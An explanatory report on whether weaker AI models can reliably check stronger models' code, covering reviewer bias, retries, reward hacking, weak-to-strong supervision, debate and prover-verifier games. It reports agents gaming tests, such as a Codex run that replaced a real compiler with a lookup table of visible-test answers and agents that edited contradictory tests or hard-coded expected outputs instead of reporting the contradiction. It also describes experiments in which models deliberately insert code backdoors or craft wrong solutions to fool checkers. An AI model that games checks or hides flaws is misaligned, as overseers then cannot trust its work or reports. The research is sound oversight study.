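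Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. The bias was generally stronger in small judges, so a company that has to use a small checker has more reason than most to avoid one from the same family as the model that wrote the code.

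### Song's test of outside reviewers

Song's October 2026 experiment compared reviewers from different companies on planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. Opus 4.6 reviewed the work in fresh sessions, without the conversation that had produced it. The three outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

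The main comparison was between two reviews by Opus 4.6, which found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), and one review each by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which found 85 (56.7%). The difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). In the mixed pair, Opus 4.6 missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, with 65 missed by both. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

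However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Opus 4.6 reviews found together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The results for single reviews cover the case where the reviewer from a different model family was weaker. The last column gives the overlap with a review by Opus 4.6, which is the number of errors both reviewers found as a share of all the errors found by either.

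| Reviewer | Errors found | Precision | Overlap with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 30.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% | 36.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped least with Opus 4.6, but it also found the fewest errors. Its F1 was 24.0%, no better than the 28.6% for a same-model review. Low overlap is partly a result of finding fewer errors, so it isn't good evidence that the models have different blind spots.

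Opus 4.6 and Flash would together find about 35% of the errors, compared with about 36% for two reviews by Opus 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These are rough estimates, made by dividing the sum of the two reviews' catch rates by one plus their overlap. Flash's lower skill cancelled out the advantage of coming from another family. Flash's slightly higher precision and lower price might still make it worth using, but Song did not compare costs. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to the best mixed pair raised the total only from 85 errors to 87.

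For code alone, the same-model review had the highest F1, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms. The outside reviewers' advantage was in the tutorials, where GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 4.6 only 24.5%. The code results come from ten programs and 50 planted errors, so they can't show which kind of reviewer is better for code.

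The records and scoring have weaknesses too. The same-model reviews came from an earlier experiment, and their records contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and treats the rest as unverified. A program checked whether each comment matched a planted error, partly by looking for words from descriptions written in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found. The main comparison used that run, which could have exaggerated the benefit of the mixed pair.

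Song also made the comparison using published results from older models that had checked 900 answers to questions for errors. Mixing models caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Changing the family and the strength separately

Song's reviewers differed in both family and skill. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to separating the two, using 37 open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The researchers measured how much the share of correct answers rose when they kept only the answers a checker accepted.

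Checkers from another family improved this share most, followed by checkers from the same family, and self-checking helped least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the writer's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models tended to be less useful for checking their own answers but more useful for checking other families' answers. Reasoning training had the same effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35 points on average and made them better at checking other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

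These findings favour a strong checker from a different family than the writer over either a strong checker from the same family or a weak one from a different family. They don't settle which of the last two is better, because Lu and colleagues averaged over all the writers in each group. The averages may also overstate the benefit of changing family, because many models outside a strong checker's family are weaker than it, and weak writers make more mistakes, and more obvious ones. None of the tasks involved code.

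A smaller test found no clear benefit. In *RubricRefine* (2026), GPT-4.1 carried out tasks with software tools, and a checker assessed its plans before they ran. The success rate was 85.2% when GPT-4.1 was also the checker and 86.1% when the checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from another company. The test included only three trials with the outside checker and none with a weaker one. According to the paper, finding out whether a different model family helps would require testing many combinations of writers and checkers.

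Such tests would also need to use the same code for every combination. In a pilot with 100 coding problems, *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) found that the false alarm rate of one panel of reviewers differed by about 40 percentage points between collections of problems, perhaps because some of the supposedly correct solutions were faulty. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of changing the model family.

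In the contest-programming test by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a weaker model from a different family, both revised Opus 4.7's drafts. GPT-5.5 repaired as many of the ten wrong drafts as Opus 4.7 did, but broke far more of the correct ones.

### Where another family has the missing knowledge

Developers' own logs are more encouraging, but they are anecdotes. One developer, paddo, had models from OpenAI, xAI and Google review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One of these bugs had caused a refund to count twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so paddo has Claude check each one.

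One large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and programmers had altered some of the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. Nobody compared the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The logs are clearer evidence for reviewing code twice than for using a different model family, and they don't show whether a cheap model from another family would be enough.

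A checker from a different model family helps most clearly when it has knowledge that the writer's family lacks. In Zietsman's experiment, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never detected the swapped aircraft fuel reserves, but Google's Gemini found the error in all five runs. Voting among Claude models would not have corrected this, because each would probably have accepted the same false rule.

A model's family is only a rough guide to which defects it will find. Amazon Q, a coding assistant that Zietsman describes as based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed an error in the check digit of ship identification numbers in all five runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it every time. Some defects escape every family, as the medical coding error did. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, none of the five models, which came from four companies, found any of the bugs in 19 of the 150 code samples.

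## What happens when code is selected or trained to pass the checker

In ordinary review, the writer submits one patch and the checker accepts or rejects it. A company can also have the writer produce many candidates and keep one the checker accepts, or train the writer by rewarding it for code the checker accepts. Both uses give wrong code many more chances to pass, so a checker good enough for ordinary review may not be good enough for either.

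### How much of the accepted code is correct

Let p be the share of the writer's candidates that are correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

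The checker from the earlier example rejects 10% of correct patches and catches 70% of defective ones, so t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. It gives these results per 1,000 candidates from each of three writers.

| Writer's success rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 630 | 90 | 88% |
| 20% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 2% | 18 | 294 | 6% |

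The bottom rows matter most for selection, because a company has little reason to generate dozens of candidates unless the writer usually fails.

Trying again until a candidate passes doesn't raise these shares. Each attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass and is correct is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹pt. Summing over all k gives pt/s, the same share as before. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. When p = 0.2, one attempt produces an accepted correct program 18% of the time and an accepted wrong one 24% of the time. With up to ten attempts, the figures are 43% and 57%.

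When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose the writer succeeds 80% of the time on 50 easy tasks and 2% of the time on 50 hard ones. After one attempt per task, the checker accepts about 37 correct programs and 18 wrong ones. If the writer keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, about 49 of those programs are correct and 51 are wrong. Nearly all the easy tasks pass early, so most of the later passes are wrong answers to hard tasks.

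These problems are small if the checker almost never accepts wrong code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares a real checker with one that accepts correct code just as often but never accepts wrong code. After N attempts per task, the success rate with the real checker is lower by at most N times the average f. If f is 0.001, the success rate after ten attempts is lower by at most one percentage point. If f is 0.3, the limit exceeds 100% after four attempts, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

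### Whether retries let a weak writer catch up

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak models could match strong ones by trying again until their programs passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The benchmarks' original tests served as the checker, and much larger sets of hidden tests determined which programs were correct. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the hidden ones.

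Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even when they passed the original tests. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have matched that rate. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models write more fragile code. The formula would predict the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass, because a lower p alone reduces the share.

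They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. At that ratio, accepting programs is worthwhile only if more than 80% of those accepted are correct. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the writer would have to succeed on at least 57% of its attempts.

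Later theory also finds a ceiling. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the shortfall depends jointly on the checker's errors and on how well the writer's candidates cover the good answers. Newer experiments are more favourable to small writers. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared eight attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one by the 32-billion-parameter version. They ran the tests supplied with each task and, from the programs that passed, chose the one the model had given the highest average probability. On the same extended version of HumanEval that Stroebl's team used, the small model scored 89.4% and the large one 85.1%. On MBPP, both scored about 78%.

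The two studies are compatible. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved most of these short tasks, and it was compared with a larger model of the same family. The 3-billion-parameter version still trailed on two of the four benchmarks after eight attempts. The comparison also favours the small model, because the large one had only one attempt and no help from the tests.

### When the writer has to supply its own tests

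Companies rarely have ready-made tests for new behaviour, so Galanti and colleagues also had the small model write tests. They used CodeT, which runs every candidate program on every generated test and favours large groups of programs that behave alike and pass many tests. The compressed 7-billion-parameter model in this comparison was about a twelfth the size of the 32-billion-parameter one.

| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 50 attempts, own tests | 7B, 50 attempts, supplied tests | 32B, one attempt |
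|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark, but on BigCodeBench they produced only a third of the improvement that the supplied tests did. Those supplied tests were unusually informative because the researchers had made them by setting aside part of the official test set.

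Galanti's team then generated 500 candidates per task to find out what was going wrong. Many correct and incorrect programs passed and failed the same generated tests, so no method of counting the results could have separated them. This put between 5 and 19 percentage points out of reach, depending on the benchmark. Guo and colleagues found that passing one generated test is weak evidence that a program is correct. Passing many is little better if they all miss the same case. A separate problem on LiveCodeBench was that none of the 500 candidates was correct for 57% of tasks, so even a perfect checker could not have chosen a correct program.

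### Choosing the best of eight patches

Selection has also worked on larger tasks. *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from open-source projects. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of them in one attempt. When it wrote eight patches for each issue and further calls to the same model chose among them, it solved 76.4%, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved in one attempt. At least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0% of the issues, so selection missed a correct patch on only 13 issues. On the other 105 unsolved issues, none of the eight patches was correct.

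The system selects a patch in two stages. First, critics judge each patch separately, voting five times on whether it resolves the issue, and the system drops any patch that gets no favourable vote. Then comparators judge the remaining patches in pairs. They see each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if they prefer it both times. The patch with the most wins becomes the answer.

Sunkaraneni's team describes the critics as using tests and records of the program running, but the prompts they publish contain only the issue and the patches. The result therefore appears to come from reading code alone. That makes it more encouraging for weak checkers, because Guo's team found that small models could hardly tell good patches from bad ones by reading.

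Comparing patches seems to explain much of the difference. The comparators alone reached 75.8%, so the critics' filter added only three solved issues. In a separate measurement, Qwen3.6-27B as the critic accepted 94% of correct patches but also 96% of wrong ones, so if two thirds of the patches were correct before its review, about two thirds of the accepted ones would be too. The same model did slightly better than chance at comparing a correct patch with a wrong one, and small advantages like this add up over many comparisons. When it reached a decision, it was right 56% of the time from the patches alone and 63% of the time when it could also see the repository.

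A yes-or-no checker becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows because ties for the highest score become more common. In a test on school mathematics problems, the yes-or-no critic gave tied top scores on 56% of problems with two candidates and 93% with eight, and it could not choose between the tied candidates. Going from two candidates to eight raised the share of correct final answers from 57% to 63% when the critic chose, and from 60% to 76% when the comparators did.

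However, comparison is not reliably better than crude rules. Choosing among eight patches per issue from Gemma 4 31B, the comparators picked a correct one 61.0% of the time, while always taking the shortest patch would have worked 62.8% of the time. On 258 programming problems, keeping a program that passed the public examples gave 75.2% correct answers, the same as the panel of model judges, which accounted for three quarters of the tokens in its runs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues conclude that a sound test that takes little compute should take precedence over a model's judgement.

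Even the successful selection on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that a weak checker could find the one correct patch among fifty, because the model writing the patches was right two thirds of the time.

### When the writer can see the tests

The formula treats f as fixed, which is reasonable when the writer produces its candidates without knowing how the checker will judge them. A coding agent that can run the tests, read the failures and revise its program can raise f by changing a wrong program until it passes.

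*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests separately checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test could require all three in one query. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

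Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible one. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, so most of the difference between strong and weak models appeared only on the hidden tests. Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000.

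In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the lookup table.

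Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score without achieving its purpose. The term overstates how much of the gap came from cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't recognise columns from joined tables. An honest but limited writer would produce the same result. Either way, the consequence is the same for a company that relies on the tests.

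Adding visible tests of combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler's gap by 25 points. Agents also cheat when they cannot pass the tests honestly. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered tests to contradict the task, and agents commonly changed the tests or hard-coded the expected answers instead of reporting the contradiction.

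Even a weak checker could be useful here if it reads the code, since a table of stored answers is easy to distinguish from a compiler. Zhao's team cites a related study in which language models detected such exploits better than hidden tests did, but also one covering 54 kinds of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

### Using the checker's verdict as a reward

Training puts more pressure on a checker than selection does, because it rewards any mistake the checker misses, making that mistake more common in the writer's later work. Suppose half of a writer's programs are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones (t = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (f = 0.3). It then accepts 60% of all programs, and 75% of those are correct. If training only teaches the writer to make its wrong programs look better, so that f rises to 0.6, the checker accepts 75% of all programs. The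 reward rises by a quarter, but still only half of the writer's programs are correct, and the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to 60%.

There is some evidence that training has this effect. Zhao's team cites a benchmark on which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite a study in which cheating in 1% of a model's training examples led to severe cheating once reinforcement learning began.

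OpenAI keeps the checks it uses as training rewards separate from the reviewer it gives engineers. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the training checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also raise false alarms. These checks can use extra information about the task to establish what was wanted. The reviewer has to work with incomplete requests and keep false alarms low.

A check that rejects half of all correct programs would be intolerable in daily review, but it can make a good reward. By the selection formula, if it accepts only 3% of wrong programs and the writer succeeds 20% of the time, 81% of the programs it rewards will be correct, compared with 43% for the checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Losing correct programs mostly wastes computing time. It does more harm if the lost programs share a feature, such as an unusual but valid design, because training then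 teaches the writer to avoid it. Trębacz's team gives a related reason for the separation: a writer trained too hard to maximise its reward may produce overly cautious or stylised code that is harder to review later.

The separation is only partial, since the writer and the reviewer are still the same model. OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds real problems in patches written by Codex and by people, to see whether the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. A fall in that rate for Codex could mean that its code had improved or that the writer had learned what the reviewer overlooks. Hidden tests and later bug reports not used in training could help distinguish these explanations for ordinary mistakes and shortcuts, but results on honest mistakes do not carry over to a writer that hides flaws on purpose.

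## What research on weak supervisors of strong models shows

AI safety researchers were studying weak supervisors before companies had more AI-written code than engineers could read. Their field, scalable oversight, is the study of how people or weaker models can judge the work of a more capable system. They worry that eventually nobody will be able to tell whether an advanced AI's work is sound. Because superhuman AI did not exist, their experiments usually used a small model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. This setup is similar to a company using a weaker model to check a stronger model's code.

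Researchers often use code to test weak supervisors because hidden tests can show whether the supervisor was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems for this reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although they ultimately want to judge work such as experimental design, which has no such tests. Code is also a standard example of work that supervisors may be unable to check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of code too complicated for people to evaluate.

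### Training a model and checking its work

Much of this research uses the weak supervisor to train a stronger model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use, the supervisor is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's finished answer. A code checker also judges finished answers, and its mistakes have different consequences from those of a supervisor used in training.

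If a supervisor mislabels 30% of a model's training examples at random, most labels for each kind of example are still right, so the model can learn the correct rule. If the supervisor judges 1,000 patches with the same error rate, about 300 of its verdicts are wrong, and nothing corrects them. Real supervisors tend to be wrong about particular kinds of example, which makes the rule harder to learn, but a trained model may still do better than its labels.

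### Critics that help people find bugs

In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022) trained models to criticise summaries so that people could judge them better. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that people had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise, much as Zhou and colleagues later found with strong writers' mistakes in mathematics. The measurements suggested that even large models can detect flaws that they cannot or do not explain. A checker asked only for comments may therefore miss a defect that a score would have revealed.

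OpenAI applied the approach to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. The function checked that the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flagged that files in a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass.

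The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in review, and the researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about which critique was best when they had no known bug to look for.

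For comparison, contractors also reviewed code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors who didn't know where each critique came from preferred the model's to the human one more than 80% of the time. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. The 63% figure is more relevant to real review, because the inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data. However, it may understate CriticGPT's advantage, because a person had already noticed all of the ChatGPT mistakes used in the test.

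CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. When contractors removed or edited its bad comments, the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than reviews people wrote without help.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, so CriticGPT was not a weak checker. The weaker supervisors in this experiment were the people. The experiment still offers some support for specialised checkers. The researchers roughly estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few of the inserted bugs.

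The code in these tests was short, and CriticGPT couldn't search a repository. Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's 2025 reviewer has reasoning, tools and access to the whole repository, and was built with targets for precision and speed. It has caught faults serious enough to block a launch. This supports the claim that model critics can help people, but Trębacz's team did not repeat the comparison with paid reviewers. They warn that engineers may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

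*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes having a weak model criticise a stronger one. It argues that criticising is easier for a weak model than labelling or judging a whole answer, because the strong model can use its own knowledge to act on a hint. This works only if the critique isn't misleading, a condition that is hard to meet for the many weak checkers that find fault with correct code.

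### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns's team asked whether a strong model could learn from a teacher less capable than itself. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out in full. With shorter names for the terms, it is

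PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student only as accurate as its teacher scores 0.

When GPT-4 was trained on answers from a teacher model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered around half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. This was across 22 language tasks. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the share to nearly 80%. The results were worse on chess puzzles, where students with the smallest teachers recovered close to none of the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like a checker's job, students usually recovered only about 10%.

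Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues think the teacher's labels mainly bring out what the student already knows. In their study of shared errors, Goel and colleagues attribute the gains to the student and teacher each knowing things the other doesn't. A student that is right 60% of the time can therefore reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time.

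Training the student does not improve the teacher. In the first example, the student reaches 75% accuracy, but a company that used the teacher to review finished code would still get 60%. The result does suggest, however, that a company could train a strong checker on a weak model's labels. This would save money on labelling, but the company would still pay to run a strong checker on every patch.

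Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter model. After five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days on the problem. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on judging mathematics, but only 0.47 on judging whether programs were correct.

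*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains why a second method worked on mathematics but made results worse on code. The method relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before any training, which was much poorer on code. One of the agents' best methods also brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Strong models could still outperform their weak supervisors, as the original research had found, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task and the models.

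Some agents found ways to avoid learning from the teacher. On the code task, one agent ran tests on the programs to see which were correct. Anthropic disqualified this because the experiment was about weak labels, but a company reviewing code should run the tests. Another agent grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were usually right. A specialised checker could learn the same shortcut if its training data came from several models of different quality, and its accuracy might then fall when a company started using a new model to write code.

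### Judging a debate or a single adviser

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both arrangements with a judge that answered alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the weaker judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The nine sets of questions covered reading, science, logic and images, and one combined mathematics with code.

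Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but this comparison favoured debate because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judges couldn't see, and even then debate didn't help Gemma 7B. When everyone had the same information, debate helped the weaker judges little or not at all, and Gemma 7B did better without it.

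When the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they noticed wrong answers much more often but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. A coding agent that submits a patch with a confident summary resembles an adviser with no opponent. The checkers that approved the faulty Selenium condition made the same mistake as these judges by accepting the author's description of it.

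Elasky's team tested a related arrangement with newer models. A strong model solves a problem, and a second instance of the same model writes a response agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, with reasons. A weaker judge reads both and classifies the solution as correct or wrong. The test used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

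The table compares this with having the writer argue for its own solution without a critic. For a set of cases where the judge's verdict was right, the last two columns give how often it verified the solution for itself rather than summarising what it had been told.

| Task | Writer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
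| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The size of the gain depends on the prompt, and a simpler prompt halved it to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

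Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's comments as claims to verify. Neither condition held in the second and third pairings. The GPT-OSS critic was no better than its judge at classifying solutions, and the judge mostly stopped verifying once it had a critic. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. A single critique brought almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

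In the three successful pairings, however, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. A company could have had nearly the same accuracy by asking the strong critic alone for a verdict. A weak judge might still be useful if the company suspects that the critic would hide the writer's mistakes, but this experiment didn't test that case.

The critics often supported their objections to code with a specific input the program would get wrong. A harness could run the program on that input, so a weak judge would only have to decide whether the output is right rather than whom to believe.

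### Code with a hidden flaw

The writers in most of these experiments made honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead had writers hide flaws on purpose. The researchers gave each model one rating as an attacker and another as a guard, using the Elo system from chess. If the writer's rating is W and the checker's is C, the checker wins with probability

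1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

Equal ratings give the checker a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

In the code game, the writer receives a competition-level Python program and inserts a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input. The altered program must still pass its original tests but give the wrong output on the chosen input. The researchers remove all comments before the checker looks for a backdoor. The writer wins only if the backdoor works and the checker doesn't flag it.

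Stronger models were better at both attacking and checking, but attacking improved more with general ability, as measured by the public ranking Chatbot Arena. In nested oversight, a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next, and every step must succeed. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight has a 10.0% chance of success in the code game, even with the best number of steps, and a lower chance for wider gaps.

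The game results were less alarming than this projection, since even the strongest writers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest checkers. A checker also wins whenever the backdoor fails to work, so its win rate doesn't measure how often it catches working backdoors. Stronger writers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. That is encouraging for weak checkers, but the backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can be spread over several files.

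The results from Elasky's team suggest that the gap in general ability between writer and judge is too crude a measure to predict how a particular pair will do. The writer solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge in the larger Qwen pair and 8.7 points more in the GPT-OSS pair, yet the critic helped the Qwen judge a lot and the GPT-OSS judge hardly at all.

### Training the writer to be checkable

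A company could also train the model that writes the code so that a weak checker can follow its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

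The remedy was a game between a large writer, which they call the prover, and a small checker, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The writer trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the checker.

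The next round's checker also trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones. By the end of the game, the helpful writer's solutions should ideally be correct and the checker should accept them (completeness). The checker should also reject every wrong solution that any writer of the same kind could produce (soundness). Soundness is much stricter than a high catch rate on ordinary mistakes, because it has to hold against a writer that searches for the checker's weaknesses.

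Over several rounds, the sneaky writer needed more and more training to fool the checker. The helpful writer became more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to judge. But it remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful writer's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%.

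The method worked when the checker was pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the writer's compute. A checker with a ten-thousandth of the compute was apparently too weak, and training became unstable. A checker as large as the writer did not become harder to fool, possibly because the writer could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner's team can't rule out that different training settings would have fixed both failures. Within the range that worked, larger checkers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attacks fooled a checker with a hundredth of the writer's compute, while some still fooled one with a thousandth until the fifth round.

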